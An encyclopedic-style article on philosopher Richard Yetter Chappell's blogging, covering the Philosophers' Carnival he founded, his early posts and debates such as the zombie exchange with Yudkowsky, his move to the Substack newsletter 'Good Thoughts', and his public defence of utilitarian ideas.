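# Richard Yetter Chappell's blogging, from "Philosophy, et cetera" to "Good Thoughts"

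## How did "Philosophy, et cetera" begin, and what was its place among philosophy blogs?

Richard Yetter Chappell is a moral philosopher who has written about philosophy online since March 2004, first on his blog "Philosophy, et cetera" and since May 2022 in his Substack newsletter "Good Thoughts". He started the blog as a second-year undergraduate at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, entered graduate school at Princeton in 2007, and went on to teach at the University of York and then the University of Miami. His posts cover most of philosophy but focus on ethics, especially the defence of utilitarian ideas.

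Consequentialist moral theories hold that what matters in choosing is how good the outcomes are. Utilitarianism is the consequentialist theory that outcomes are better the more well-being they contain, counting everyone's equally. The usual alternative is deontology, the view that some acts, such as killing one person to save several, are wrong even when they bring about the better outcome. Chappell's later posts also often discuss effective altruism (EA), the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Many people in that movement accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and so worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

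In his first post, *A new blog* (18 March 2004), Chappell described the site as a place to "splurge out" whatever thoughts came to him, and supposed it might help him revise for a political philosophy test the following Tuesday. He named moral philosophy as his main interest and promised posts on Alonzo Fyfe's "desire utilitarianism", a theory that judges people's desires, rather than their acts directly, by whether those desires tend to fulfil or thwart other desires. Three years later he told an interviewer that he had simply had a lot of ideas and nowhere to put them. In *Blogging Philosophy* (2007), Chappell recalled that the blog was a notebook until other people joined in. He was a student in New Zealand, and those people mostly lived on the other side of the world.

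### The philosophy blogs of the mid-2000s and the Carnival

Chappell had many other philosophy bloggers to talk to. David Chalmers, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness, kept a directory of several hundred names, *Philosophical Weblogs*, which he dates to the "heyday of blogs in the mid-2000s". Some of the sites carried news of the profession. Others were group blogs on a single subject, such as PEA Soup for ethics, Certain Doubts for the theory of knowledge and Prosblogion for the philosophy of religion. Some departments had their own blogs (Michigan's was called Go Grue), and many professors, graduate students and amateurs wrote alone. Chalmers lists Chappell among the individuals. He also notes that many of the blogs are now inactive or dead.

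Readers had to search site by site for good posts, and new bloggers had no obvious way to get noticed. In August 2004, five months after his first post, Chappell proposed a philosophy blog "carnival" in *Philosophers' Carnival?* (2004), modelled on the science blog carnival Tangled Bank. Bloggers would each email a link to their best recent post to a host, who would publish all the links together with a short excerpt from each. A different blog would host each time, with one central website for the whole series. He argued that this would give little-known blogs an audience and let busy readers find the best work in one place.

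The first edition, *Philosophers' Carnival #1* (Chappell 2004), came out nine days later and linked to nineteen posts on eighteen blogs. Bloggers had submitted some of the posts ("either voluntarily or with a little gentle prodding"), and Chappell had picked others himself. They are a fair sample of what people were blogging about: whether a murderer who wants to do the most harm should choose a young victim or an old one, whether the state may execute only those who are mentally competent, whether zombies are conceivable, and a proof that God is made of gluten. In the opening item, a blogger at Fake Barn Country disagreed with Tim Mulgan's argument against "satisficing" versions of consequentialism, on which an outcome need only be good enough. Mulgan had argued that these versions cannot escape the charge of demanding too much without running into a devastating counterexample.

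A month later, Chappell wrote in *Philosophers' Carnival Update* (2004) that the project was at a critical stage. He had padded the first two editions with posts from major blogs whose authors had never sent anything in. He asked for links to the Carnival, submissions, and more volunteers to host. He wanted the university and subject group blogs to supply a solid core of submissions that would support the lesser-known writers, and he limited submissions to one per author rather than one per blog so that everyone on a group blog could enter.

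*Philosophers' Carnival Hosting* (2005), a post that Chappell evidently revised later, sets out the routine for new hosts. Volunteers emailed Chappell and joined a list. Soon after the previous edition appeared, the next host could post a call for submissions, noting whether rigorous or popular pieces had the better chance. Bloggers submitted links through an online form. The host read the submissions, dropped any that lacked philosophical substance, added other posts (which could include one of the host's own), and described each briefly, keeping editorial commentary short. The finished post had to link to the Carnival's homepage, and the host emailed Chappell the post's address. Hosts gained traffic, because every blogger in the edition had a reason to link to it. Chappell (2004) advertised hosting to smaller blogs as a source of many new links and visitors, though he gave no figures.

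After the seventh edition of the Philosophers' Carnival, in December 2004, Chappell (2004) admitted in a comment that he had half expected it to peter out within a couple of months. That edition's host had called for more entries from women and from philosophers working in the continental and historical traditions. Chappell, who prefers the analytic style, agreed. By September 2008 the Carnival had reached its 78th edition, hosted by Oxford's Uehiro Centre. *Philosophers' Carnival LXXVIII* (2008) is a selection on practical ethics for a wide audience.

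Quality was the carnival's weak point. According to *Reflections on Hosting the Philosopher's Carnival* (2008), 20 of the 41 submissions for a February 2008 edition were not about philosophy. Most of the rest came from bloggers submitting their own work, which the host found "in general not very impressive", so the host spent a weekend searching Chalmers's directory for better posts. An open call attracts the people who most want exposure, which served one of Chappell's two aims but worked against the other. An edition was good when someone searched for posts by hand.

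In February 2012, William Rapaport (2012) recommended the Carnival on the website AskPhilosophers, adding that Brian Leiter, who runs the widely read blog Leiter Reports, always linked to it. Leiter stopped linking to it later that year, citing its declining quality. On 7 October, Chappell (2012) announced in *Philosophers' Carnival* that he was stepping down after eight years and mentioned a "recent slump". Tristan Haze, who wrote the blog Sprachlogik, took over two days later with edition 144. By that count, Chappell had overseen 143 editions, about one every three weeks.

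In *Philosophers' Carnival #144 + Statement of New Direction* (2012), Haze called the previous edition "a complete scandal" and said that hosts had treated the Carnival as a bit of fun. He also thought they had passed over established bloggers, including Chappell, out of a misguided wish to be fair to unknown ones. He put showcasing posts ahead of helping lesser-known bloggers. Daily Nous, a news site for the profession, reported in *The Return of The Service Previously Known As Philosopher's Carnival* that the project came back in 2017 after a hiatus, as "Philosophical Blog Posts", with a new edition every two months. The aims the site quotes for the old Carnival are Chappell's original two plus a third, to promote "the free online dissemination of serious philosophy", which is close to Haze's 2012 wording.

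### What the blog was about

At the end of each year, starting in 2004, Chappell posted a summary of his views under the title "My Web of Beliefs", with links to the posts that argued for them. The reviews show how widely an early blogger could range without an editor asking for a specialism. In *2007*, Chappell (2007) covered metaphysics, mind, science, moral theory, applied ethics, politics, economics and religion, as well as the Santa Claus myth and how to split household chores. He was a firm atheist, and in his political posts he often returned to the idea that reasons should count for more than votes. In one post from that December, he imagined a society split 60/40 into two factions that always vote as blocs. He argued that majority rule there would be a large oligarchy, since the votes of the 40 per cent could never make a difference. Chappell's *2008* (2008) covers a similar range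 of topics, with more on metaphysics and on how to do philosophy.

A short post from 23 December 2007 shows his method at this stage. The philosopher Galen Strawson had written that if he were to die instantly, without foreseeing or experiencing it, he would lose nothing. His future life is not a possession that anyone could take from him, Strawson thought, any more than something is taken from a piece of string by the fact that it isn't longer. Chappell began with the string. If it could have been longer and somebody cut it short, then the extra length surely *was* taken from it. He then looked for an assumption that would make sense of Strawson's claim and found one: perhaps an object with additional parts would be a different object, so that this very string could not have been longer. But nobody believes that about people. Chappell's grandfather could have lived another day and been the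 same man. With that out of the way he set out an argument:

1. An event harms someone if it makes their life go worse than it otherwise would have gone.
2. Death deprives a life of experiences that it would otherwise have contained.
3. Experiences can enrich a life, so depriving someone of them can make the life go worse than it otherwise would have gone.

It follows that death can harm us. Strawson seems to want to reject the second premise, so Chappell argued for it separately. His grandfather could have lived an extra day. If he had, he would have had experiences that he did not in fact have. So his death meant that he missed experiences he would otherwise have had, which is all the second premise means. Chappell asked which of these steps anyone could deny.

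The best candidate is the first premise, that being worse off than one might have been is enough for harm. Chappell makes the second premise hard to dispute by taking "deprives" to mean only "would have had, but didn't", and Strawson could accept that and still say that nobody has suffered a loss. The argument therefore depends mainly on the first premise. The ancient philosopher Epicurus denied it about death, arguing that once death comes, no one is left to be worse off. The premise is very plausible in other cases (a child who never gets the schooling she could have had is harmed even if she never knows it), but in this post Chappell assumes it without arguing for it. It is also a natural premise for a utilitarian, who values an event by comparing how lives go with it and without it.

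Chappell's utilitarianism in these years already resembled his later view in some respects. He had what he called "old concerns" about *maximizing* consequentialism, on which the only right act is the one with the best outcome, so that someone who gives away half her income still acts wrongly if she could have given more. He also described his framework as indirect utilitarianism, on which well-being is the standard for judging how things go, but people may do better by that standard if they live by good habits and rules than if they try to calculate each time. He credited part of the idea to Peter Railton's "sophisticated hedonist", who wants a happy life and has learned that aiming at happiness in every act is a poor way to get one. In 2007 he used the same framework against David Benatar's book *Better Never to Have Been*, in which Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a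 harm.

Chappell also worried early on about how much morality asks of people. Liam Murphy had argued that people need do no more than their fair share of good, even when others fail to do theirs. Chappell replied that fairness strengthens the demands of benevolence. Yet he favoured a "minimalist" account of what individuals owe, because he thought political action was a better way to advance the general good. That view is a little at odds with his later support for effective altruism, whose supporters ask a lot of private donors. He thought the best objection to utilitarianism he had met was G. A. Cohen's argument about fungibility, roughly that valuable things are not interchangeable, so replacing one with something slightly better can lose something that a sum of value leaves out.

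### The zombie exchange with Yudkowsky

Chappell's most widely read opponent in this period was probably Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence who then posted at Overcoming Bias. The two met in March 2008, and the next day Chappell (2008) wrote up their disagreements in *Arguing with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky held that words like "should" reduce to the ultimate norms that the speaker accepts. Chappell had believed something similar in 2005 but had come to think that this view leaves nothing truly normative and implies that people in many moral disputes are talking past each other. They also disagreed about consciousness, which Chappell took to be a further fact over and above the physical facts.

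In a second post, Chappell criticized Yudkowsky's method, saying that he assumes explaining why people hold a belief is enough to refute it. Chappell argued that a causal account of why philosophers defend non-physical consciousness does not show that their arguments are bad, and that most clever people outside philosophy never encounter the strongest of those arguments.

Yudkowsky answered with a 6,600-word essay, *Zombies! Zombies?*, on the most famous of them. A philosophical zombie is an exact physical copy of a person that talks and acts the same way but has no inner experience. According to the argument, if such a creature is even possible, then the physical facts do not settle whether anyone is conscious, and consciousness must be something extra. Yudkowsky's main complaint was about cause and effect. Zombie philosophers would write the same papers about consciousness as real ones,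 for the same physical reasons, so consciousness would play no part in why anybody writes about it. Chappell replied in the comments that this is strange but not contradictory. Yudkowsky then argued that there is a contradiction. The zombie world contains every cause of his saying "I think therefore I am", and his inward awareness certainly seems to be among those causes. The word "consciousness", if it means anything, refers to that awareness or to whatever makes him report it. So the zombie world contains consciousness, which by definition it lacks. He did not offer this as a strict proof, since *Zombie Responses* treats the causal step as an empirical claim to which he gives a "rather high probability".

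Chappell rejects that step. He had already conceded that it is "a bit odd" for consciousness not to cause the words he types about it, but he found the alternatives worse. In *Zombie Rationality* (2008), he argued that a belief gets its content partly from experience, so a zombie has no real beliefs, only physical states that play the same role in behaviour. He also argued that a person's evidence includes their experiences, which the brain, taken as a purely physical system, cannot access. On this view, someone who concludes "I am conscious" reasons well from all their evidence, even though their zombie twin makes the same noises for no good reason. Several commenters objected that evidence with no effect on what anyone says is a peculiar kind of evidence. Chappell replied that he did not expect to persuade hardened materialists. He was showing that his view is coherent, and Yudkowsky's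 argument does not show otherwise, but holding the view does mean giving up the ordinary thought that people talk about their experiences because they have them.

### Recognition

While he was still an undergraduate, Chappell collected compliments from other bloggers and posted them on the site. Brandon Watson of Siris, who hosted the second Carnival, thought him "very likely to accomplish something significant". Chappell selected this praise himself, so better evidence of his standing is that Ophelia Benson interviewed him for an article on blogging in the first 2007 issue of *The Philosophers' Magazine*. He had not yet begun graduate school, while the other three philosophers she interviewed, Leiter, Nigel Warburton and H. E. Baber, were all well established. The status of blogs was itself in dispute. Benson explains in *Whither blogging?* that she wrote partly to tease her editor, Julian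 Baggini, who had put up a parody blog with a single entry calling blogging a waste of his time and the reader's.

In July 2009 the site Blogs.com asked Leiter to choose the top ten philosophy blogs. In *10 Notable Philosophy Blogs*, Leiter (2009) included his own blog and remarked that more than ten were worth recommending. Chappell was pleased to report that "Philosophy, et cetera" was on the list, and said he would also have included a blog on philosophical method from the Arché centre at St Andrews. Being on the list is better evidence of the blog's standing than being in Chalmers's directory, which listed nearly every philosophy blog, but it still reflects only Leiter's judgment.

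By then the blog was aimed at insiders. Chappell had once assumed that online discussion should be open to anybody, but after some frustrating exchanges in 2008 he gave that up and began deleting poor comments and banning repeat offenders. In *About this blog* (2009), he invited academic philosophers and graduate students to comment right away but asked everyone else to read the rules carefully first. The stricter policy does not seem to have reduced discussion much. Looking back in 2022, Chappell described his first couple of years as "very undergrad-y" and said reader engagement peaked in the few years after 2006, when posts commonly drew dozens of comments.

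## Why does he blog, and what changed with the move to Substack?

By 2025 Chappell had published three books and about twenty academic papers. Yet in an interview for the newsletter *Why Philosophy?* (2025) he called blogging the central way he does philosophy and the one he values most. He enjoys the challenge of fitting an insight into 500 to 1,500 words, and he likes the quick replies from people who disagree but are interested enough to argue. He often starts from an assumption other people make that annoys him.

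### The case for blogs

Chappell had set out a general case for blogging in *The Medium of Philosophy* in March 2009, while he was a graduate student. Philosophers, he wrote, usually talk an idea over in the pub, write it up, show the draft to friends, perhaps present it at a conference, and then submit it to a journal. He thought blogging was like pub talk but also had a good deal in common with conferences, and he pointed out that a blog post is already a publication.

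Chappell argued that blog discussions are often better than conference talks. People can take as long as they need over a written reply. Readers can leave a boring post or skip an obtuse question, so writers with nothing worthwhile to say soon lose their audience. The participants can also be anywhere. One of his favourite exchanges was with Jamie Dreier of Brown University in the United States, while he was in Australia. Thomas Nadelhoffer had made a similar point on Leiter Reports (2006). He said conference speakers usually lack the time to answer a probing question properly, whereas one paper he had followed online drew 47 comments and a productive exchange.

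Chappell granted that small seminars, where everyone has done the reading and joins in, are better still. He also said that a blog's quality depends on who takes part, and that he had in mind a good one like PEA Soup, which makes his comparison with an ordinary talk a little unfair. The freedom to leave also has a drawback, because a captive audience sometimes hears out an argument it would have clicked away from and changes its mind.

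He made a bolder claim about journal articles. Some need ten thousand words, he admitted, but the core insight of most would fit in an 800-word post. He said the rest is "tying up loose ends" or repetition for struggling readers, and authors could move it to separate linked pages. Many readers of journal articles will sympathize, but the loose ends are often objections, and the strength of an argument depends on how well it answers them. Chappell's short post on Strawson and death, for example, is clear and quick, but it assumes the premise that an opponent would most want to dispute. A journal referee would probably have asked him to defend that premise, which would have taken pages.

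### Does blogging help on the job market?

On the same day, in *Academic Blogging* (2009), Chappell asked why so few graduate students blogged. He thought the reason was mainly inertia, but some feared that a hiring committee would find their half-baked posts and think less of them. In reply, he supposed that 10% of a candidate's applications would succeed without a blog. He also supposed that a committee that read the blog would have a 10% chance of being put off if it was going to hire the candidate, and only a 2% chance of being won over if it was not.

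- The candidate loses 10% of the 10% of applications that would have succeeded, which is 1 percentage point.
- The candidate gains 2% of the 90% that would have failed, which is 1.8 points.
- The success rate therefore rises from 10% to 10.8%.

The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. Someone whom nine committees in ten would reject anyway has little to lose by blogging. In general, blogging helps if the chance of winning over an unwilling committee, divided by the chance of putting off a willing one, exceeds *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate without a blog. At a 10% success rate that threshold is one ninth, and Chappell's figures give a ratio of one fifth, which is above it.

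The result then depends on the 2%, which he made up for the example. He called his assumptions "the most unfriendly", but a figure of 1% would be worse, and blogging would then do slight harm. According to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2007), Ivan Tribble wrote in a 2005 *Chronicle of Higher Education* column that blogging had never helped a candidate on any search committee he had served on, and had often hurt. That is one man's experience, but it suggests a figure near zero. A commenter in the Crooked Timber discussion *Blogging and Academia* (2004) was more hopeful. She thought that name recognition could be very helpful, and that a blog would hurt only if somebody on the committee was looking for problems. An interviewer had once complained to her that she had too many publications.

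Holding the 2% fixed is also a problem. Chappell said that the benefit grows as a candidate's default chances shrink, but his figures imply that a blog would nearly triple a 1% success rate, to 2.9%, which is hard to believe. Success rates are low because many people apply for each job, and that competition makes it hard for a blog to turn someone into the top candidate. The estimate also turns negative for candidates whose chances are above one in six. Finalists' chances are often better than that, and committees are probably more likely to look up a finalist's blog than to read those of several hundred applicants.

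A commenter raised a different objection, that one hostile member of a hiring committee may be enough to block a candidate. If each of five members independently has a 10% chance of being put off, the chance that at least one objects is about 41%. Chappell had earlier asked whether committees changed the balance between gains and losses. A veto does change it, but he did not return to the point. Another reader replied that perhaps only one member in five reads philosophy blogs, which brings the chance back close to 10%. The first commenter agreed, and added that a member who reads them would probably view blogging favorably.

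| Assumptions | Success rate without a blog | With a blog |
|---|---|---|
| Chappell's own | 10% | 10.8% |
| 1% chance of winning over an unwilling committee | 10% | 9.9% |
| No chance of winning one over | 10% | 9% |
| Any of five members can veto, other figures unchanged | 10% | 7.7% |
| One of three equally placed finalists | 33.3% | 31.3% |

Most of these changes are small. Chappell suggested in the comments that the net effect might be negligible, in which case the fear of blogging is also groundless. That conclusion is safer than the one he drew from the 10.8% figure.

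He also considered the fear that someone else would publish a blogger's idea first. He doubted that blogging was any riskier than speaking at a conference, and suggested that nervous students could keep their dissertation topics off their blogs. Five years later, in *Blogs and Articles* (2014), he was less relaxed about credit. He noted that a forthcoming paper by Thomas Kroedel in the journal *Noûs* had a central idea very like one from Chappell's own 2011 post on consciousness and causation. He did not suggest that Kroedel had taken it, but complained that writing a journal article is the only way to get professional credit for an idea, even though many papers would be better as blog posts. He offered no remedy, and told himself to hurry up and turn more of his posts into articles.

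### The rules for comments

Chappell's case for blogs rests on the discussion, so it matters who can take part. In August 2007 another blogger kept one of Chappell's comments off his site. In *Deleted Comment* (2007) Chappell objected that a blog is like "an open seminar or common room", and that a short note declining to argue would have been less rude.

Within a year he was deleting comments himself. In May 2008 he proposed to remove any comment that was both long and, "by my lights", unproductive. He would email it back to its author, who could post it elsewhere and leave a link. He worried that later readers would feel obliged to read a long ramble, or would think the conversation had moved on to the rambler's topic. He would have preferred to grey out weak comments, but Blogger, the software that ran his site, couldn't do that.

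By August, in *Drive-by Commenting* (2008), he was telling newcomers that he deleted comments that didn't engage with the specific topic, and that it was a bad sign if they couldn't point to the passage they were answering. Regulars could still suggest tangents, and anyone with a sweeping criticism could use a separate open thread. The policy fit the way he wrote, since he believed that arguments make progress only in small steps and tried to deal with one question or argument per post. When one commenter told him that a true philosopher doesn't censor others, Chappell replied that free speech means people may start their own blogs, and banned the commenter.

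The 2008 policy does not formally contradict the 2007 complaint, because Chappell's own deleted comment had been on topic. But in practice the policy was closer to what he had complained about than he might have liked, since the blogger who blocked him had also judged the comment unconstructive by his own standards. Still, the rules made the blog more like the seminars that Chappell thought were better than blogging, with participants who have done the reading and someone to keep them on topic.

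### How the old blogs declined

Chappell's April 2008 guide for new bloggers shows how philosophy blogs found readers. Most bloggers checked who was linking to them, so a newcomer could get noticed by listing other blogs, leaving intelligent comments on them and, best of all, writing a substantial reply to someone's post. Newcomers could also find readers through the Philosophers' Carnival. These methods all relied on bloggers arguing with each other on their own sites.

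In *Moving to Substack* (2022), Chappell wrote that the old blogosphere had "largely died off" as engagement moved to Facebook and Twitter. He kept his blog going to organize his thoughts, and sometimes had a good discussion after sharing a post on Facebook. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher who started his blog in April 2006, gives the same account in *Twenty Years of The Splintered Mind* (2026). He writes that academic blogs were cool in 2006, but most of them died after the rise of Facebook and Twitter. He sees something of a revival on Substack, which publishes posts on the web and emails them to subscribers, but nothing like the days when graduate students everywhere put off their work by checking the blogs.

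These accounts come from the memories of two bloggers who kept going and who read each other's work, and neither measured anything. But they agree on the order of events, and Chalmers's directory of mostly inactive blogs fits what they say. Schwitzgebel's reasons for continuing to blog are close to those Chappell gave in 2009. Writing a thousand words a week keeps Schwitzgebel thinking about new things, he gets comments from experts and non-experts, and he can publish ideas that would never become journal articles.

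By Chappell's own count, he had written over 2,000 posts by May 2022 and received over 14,000 comments, not counting spam. That is about seven comments per post, compared with the dozens he remembers from the best years. The site had also had over 5 million page views since 2010, or roughly 400,000 a year. In March 2009 he had reported half a million visits in total, about 100,000 a year. This doesn't establish a fourfold rise, since one visitor can open several pages, but it suggests that plenty of people still came. Many of them were, in his words, "random google hits", and they left without joining a conversation.

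### Starting "Good Thoughts"

On 6 May 2022, after 18 years on the old site, Chappell announced that he was moving to Substack. Google was no longer supporting Blogger well, and he wanted to see if he could do better elsewhere. Comments were one problem, and a standing notice on the old blog invited readers to email him their comments if the form wasn't working. Schwitzgebel stayed on Blogger and copies his posts to Substack. Two of the nine comments on his anniversary post are advertisements for a trading adviser.

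Chappell also said he would think more about his audience in "Good Thoughts" than he had in "Philosophy, et cetera", which he called a "self-indulgent project". He planned to write more self-contained posts and rely less on links to earlier ones for background. This reverses part of his 2009 argument, in which he proposed keeping the main text short by moving supporting material to linked pages. That suits regular readers who already know the other pages, but someone arriving from a search engine has to follow the links or give up.

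Two posts show the difference. *Emergence and Incremental Probability* (2022), published on the old blog in January, opens with the title of an earlier post and the names of two philosophers he had argued against in it. Its subject is whether one person's small contribution to a large collective effect makes any difference. By the second paragraph he is revising an assumption of "counterfactual determinacy" from the earlier post, so a newcomer would have to read that post first. *Beneficentrism* (2022), from his first week on Substack, begins with what philosophers usually discuss about utilitarianism and why he thinks they are looking in the wrong place. He then says in ordinary words that it's "really important to help others", however distant or different they may be. This post also has some jargon ("deontic constraints" is in the first sentence), but a newcomer doesn't have to look up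 an earlier post.

The contrast is less sharp across the two blogs overall. In January and February 2022, months before the move, Chappell was already writing posts on longtermism and rule consequentialism that an outsider could follow, and in 2015 he had spent a year on an article about the ethics of procreation for the general magazine *Aeon*. Post length also changed, mainly among the shortest posts. On the old blog he mixed essays with notes of a few sentences, and his complaint about professional credit was under 200 words. A 2023 post from "Good Thoughts" is a seven-minute read, probably well over a thousand words. In 2014 he had wanted to turn posts into articles, but in 2022 he turned his short book on the philosopher Derek Parfit into a series of posts, reasoning that more people read blog posts than books.

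The University of Miami gave Chappell tenure in 2022, so he no longer had to worry about hiring committees. He also had more time to blog than most professors. According to his review of the year (2022), a grant from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, let him take the academic year off from his faculty job. He spent it on research and outreach, including the blog and the website utilitarianism.net, and visited Oxford's Global Priorities Institute for the autumn term. By the end of December he had written some fifty Substack posts and several new pages for the website. The grant partly answers his 2014 complaint, because an institution was now paying for blogging. Readers may want to bear in mind that Longview has close ties to effective altruism, a movement the blog often defends.

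### Who reads it now

"Good Thoughts" passed 2,000 subscribers in early November 2022, after Substack featured it on its main page for a couple of days. Some of those subscribers came from the old blog's email list, which Chappell carried over, but he did not say how many. In the April 2025 interview he gave the total as "5000+". On these figures, the newsletter gained over 300 subscribers a month in its first half-year, including those from the old list, and about 100 a month after that. The directory Sidestack lists more than 6,000 free subscribers, without giving a source. It also lists paid subscriptions at $8 a month or $80 a year for readers who want to support him and see occasional subscriber-only posts.

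Substack itself brings in some readers. When Chappell announced the newsletter on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists, one new subscriber asked in the comments on *New substack on utilitarian ethics* (2022) why he also seemed to be signed up to "Bentham's Bulldog". Chappell looked into it and explained that Substack shows people a list of other newsletters after they subscribe, whereas the old bloggers had to add such links by hand.

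Chappell also reposted his writing related to effective altruism on the EA Forum, leaving out most of his other posts, as he explained in *Good Thoughts (substack) 2022 review*. His early posts there received modest scores from readers' votes, with 21 points for his review of 2022 and 18 for *How Useful is Utilitarianism?* (2022). In December 2023, *Doing Good Effectively is Unusual* received 175 points and 27 comments, according to the mirror site GreaterWrong (2023), which puts it among the forum's more popular posts that month. By then he had readers who cared about his conclusions as well as his arguments, which had rarely been the case in the days of the Carnival.

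Chappell still writes for a fairly specialized audience of academics and "academic-adjacent" readers. In a comment on the forum about persuading the wider public, he agreed that effective altruism needs marketers but said that he would make a poor one. He sees his job as clarifying which views are philosophically justified.

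## How does he defend utilitarian ideas to the public?

Michael Huemer, a philosopher who defends common-sense morality, argued in "Why I Am Not a Utilitarian" that utilitarianism faces too many counterexamples, and that people's intuitions about them are too strong. Chappell replied in January 2022, a few months before he left the old blog, with *Utilitarianism and Reflective Equilibrium*, which argues that something close to utilitarianism fits common sense better than deontology does.

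Reflective equilibrium is a standard method for testing moral theories. As Kauppinen and Hirvelä explain in *Reflective Equilibrium* (2022), people begin with their existing convictions, such as that torment is bad, and look for general principles that would explain them. They also consider independent arguments for those principles. If a principle and a conviction conflict, they may have to give up either one. The process ends when the remaining principles and convictions fit together.

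The method doesn't settle which of the two to give up, and Chappell and Huemer disagree about that. Chappell thinks utilitarianism mostly conflicts with verdicts about unusual cases. He calls these conflicts shallow because a utilitarian can explain most of what underlies the verdicts. He thinks deontology conflicts with convictions about what is worth caring about, and that these conflicts are deep and can't be resolved.

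### The surgeon and the five patients

In the best-known counterexample to utilitarianism, five patients will soon die unless each gets an organ transplant. A surgeon could save all five by killing a healthy man who comes into the hospital and transplanting his organs. This would leave four more people alive, yet most people think the killing would be wrong.

Chappell had already answered this in *Counterexamples to consequentialism* (2012). First, a real surgeon who did this would be reckless, because no surgeon could be confident of getting away with it, and people would stop trusting hospitals if the story came out. A utilitarian can condemn the surgeon for taking that risk, and can also want doctors to be deeply reluctant to kill. Second, Chappell considers a case in which the voice of God assures the surgeon that nobody will ever find out and that no other harm will follow. Accepting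 the killing is still "a bitter pill to swallow" for him, but after vividly imagining the lives of the five, he has "no trouble at all" endorsing it in this very unusual situation.

He grants that anyone who still thinks it clearly wrong to kill one person and give his organs to five others will find utilitarianism counterintuitive here. But he asks whether deontology has worse implications, and why five people should die and one live just because the five were the ones whose organs failed. He also thinks that impartial observers should hope for the best outcome, so on a deontological view they should often hope that other people act wrongly. And he finds it "completely wild" to say that keeping a deathbed promise, one of Huemer's examples, matters more than many innocent lives.

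A reader asked whether this last point was just an "incredulous stare", since a deontologist could be equally incredulous in return. Chappell replied that deontologists usually talk about what is right or wrong, and that their claims sound much less plausible when restated as claims about what is important. He conceded that no argument can move someone who isn't bothered by the restated claims.

That spring, Chappell and Huemer debated on the YouTube channel of Matthew Adelstein, who writes the newsletter "Bentham's Bulldog". According to Chappell's write-up, *Utilitarianism Debate with Michael Huemer* (2022), Huemer's main reply was that intuitions about cases are more reliable than intuitions about general principles. Chappell answered that this claim is itself a general principle, so by Huemer's own standards it shouldn't settle a particular dispute. He also argued that people who think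 harder about the cases should prefer that one person die rather than five, and should choose that outcome if they can.

Huemer also insisted that the act itself seems wrong, apart from the killer's bad character. Chappell doubted that people have a separate intuition about the act, and he wasn't sure what Huemer meant by "wrong". Chappell is interested in how strong a person's reasons for acting are. As a compromise, he suggested that perhaps the killing has some indefinable property of wrongness, but one that gives nobody a good reason to let five people die.

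Few deontologists would accept this compromise, since they think an act's wrongness is a decisive reason not to do it. Chappell's better argument is that there shouldn't be "a total disconnect" between what people should care about and what they should do. But moderate deontologists can agree. They think people should usually bring about the outcome that matters most, and that constraints forbid this in a limited range of cases. To rule out their view, Chappell needs the stronger claim that what people should care about and what they should do never differ, which is much closer to consequentialism itself.

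### Naive and prudent utilitarians

Chappell's approval of the surgeon depends on a guarantee from God, which real people never get. He took up the real-world question in *Naïve vs Prudent Utilitarianism*, posted on 11 November 2022, the week Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Bankman-Fried, later convicted of fraud, had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors.

A naive utilitarian works out the most obvious consequences of an act and goes ahead if the total is positive. Chappell compares this person to an archer who ignores the wind, aims straight at the target and misses. A prudent utilitarian still wants the best outcome but allows for errors in people's calculations, as a good archer adjusts for the wind. Chappell borrows a list of reasons for distrusting such calculations from the philosopher J. L. Mackie. People lack time and information, they favour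 themselves and those they love, and others may copy a justified exception in cases where it isn't justified.

Suppose, for illustration, that the surgeon's plan saves four lives on balance if it works, but loses a hundred if it is discovered and patients start avoiding hospitals. The killing then has positive expected value only if the chance of success is above 100/104, or about 96%. Chappell says most people who think they have found such an exception are wrong, so a surgeon who feels 99% sure should not trust that figure. He thinks a prudent utilitarian would rarely even consider violating someone's rights, just as a careful driver doesn't consider swerving into oncoming traffic.

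Rule utilitarianism holds that an act is right if it follows rules that would do the most good if people generally adopted them. Chappell's prudent utilitarian instead judges acts by their results and uses good rules only as a means to good results, much as in the indirect utilitarianism of his early posts.

One commenter on the EA Forum quoted a post from the group blog Crooked Timber, which said that utilitarians refuse to do "systematic post-mortems" when their theory is implicated in a disaster. Chappell replied that he was discussing what the theory justifies, while the post seemed to be about how people misuse it. This fairly answers anyone who thinks utilitarianism recommends fraud, but it doesn't show how often people who accept the theory will overrate their own judgment. A naive utilitarian may well believe that he has already allowed for his own errors. Chappell thinks the idea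 that accepting utilitarianism would do harm has no "empirical credibility", but he offers arguments for this rather than data. In a textbook chapter, *The abusability objection* (2023), he also questions whether such harm would count against the truth of the theory.

In *The train to crazy town* (June 2026), he again recommends common-sense constraints to limit the damage from bad reasoning. As a second safeguard, he suggests dividing one's resources among several credible moral outlooks, so that they don't all go to an outlook on which the stakes are enormous.

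### Beneficentrism

Chappell thinks most of utilitarianism's practical importance doesn't depend on cases like the surgeon's. In his post *Beneficentrism*, he proposed that name for the view that promoting the general welfare is deeply important and should be among a person's central life projects. A beneficentrist can believe in rights that nobody may violate, care more about family than strangers, and deny that anyone has to do the most good possible. Chappell (2023) calls beneficentrism "utilitarianism minus the controversial bits" in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*.

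The view is so broad that it is unclear what people must do to follow it. One reader on the EA Forum wondered whether half an hour of volunteering a week would be enough. Chappell replied that he had left "central life project" vague on purpose, since more is better and he didn't want to draw attention to the minimum. The reader also thought that where people give matters more than how central giving is to their lives, since 1% of an income given to a very effective charity could do more good than 10% given to typical ones.

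Chappell's 2023 paper puts more weight on effectiveness. One example comes from Oxfam, whose British chief executive had said that working only where schooling is cheap would mean abandoning children in places like South Sudan. Chappell asks readers to suppose that Oxfam can educate either 100 children in South Sudan or 1,000 in Bangladesh. Some children will go without either way, but choosing South Sudan leaves out 900 more. This is a good reply to the charge of abandonment, but it doesn't settle whether the worst-off have a special claim to help. Chappell says that critics could usefully develop intuitions about fairness into a proper objection.

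Amod Lele, a philosopher who blogs at Love of All Wisdom, rejects beneficentrism for a different reason. He thinks people are obliged to promote the welfare of those they deal with directly, such as family, friends, co-workers and perhaps neighbours. In his view, they must also avoid harming anybody else, but helping people outside their circle goes beyond duty. Chappell replied that people would do well to devote at least 10% of their efforts or resources to doing as much good as possible, and that he wasn't much interested in whether this was a duty.

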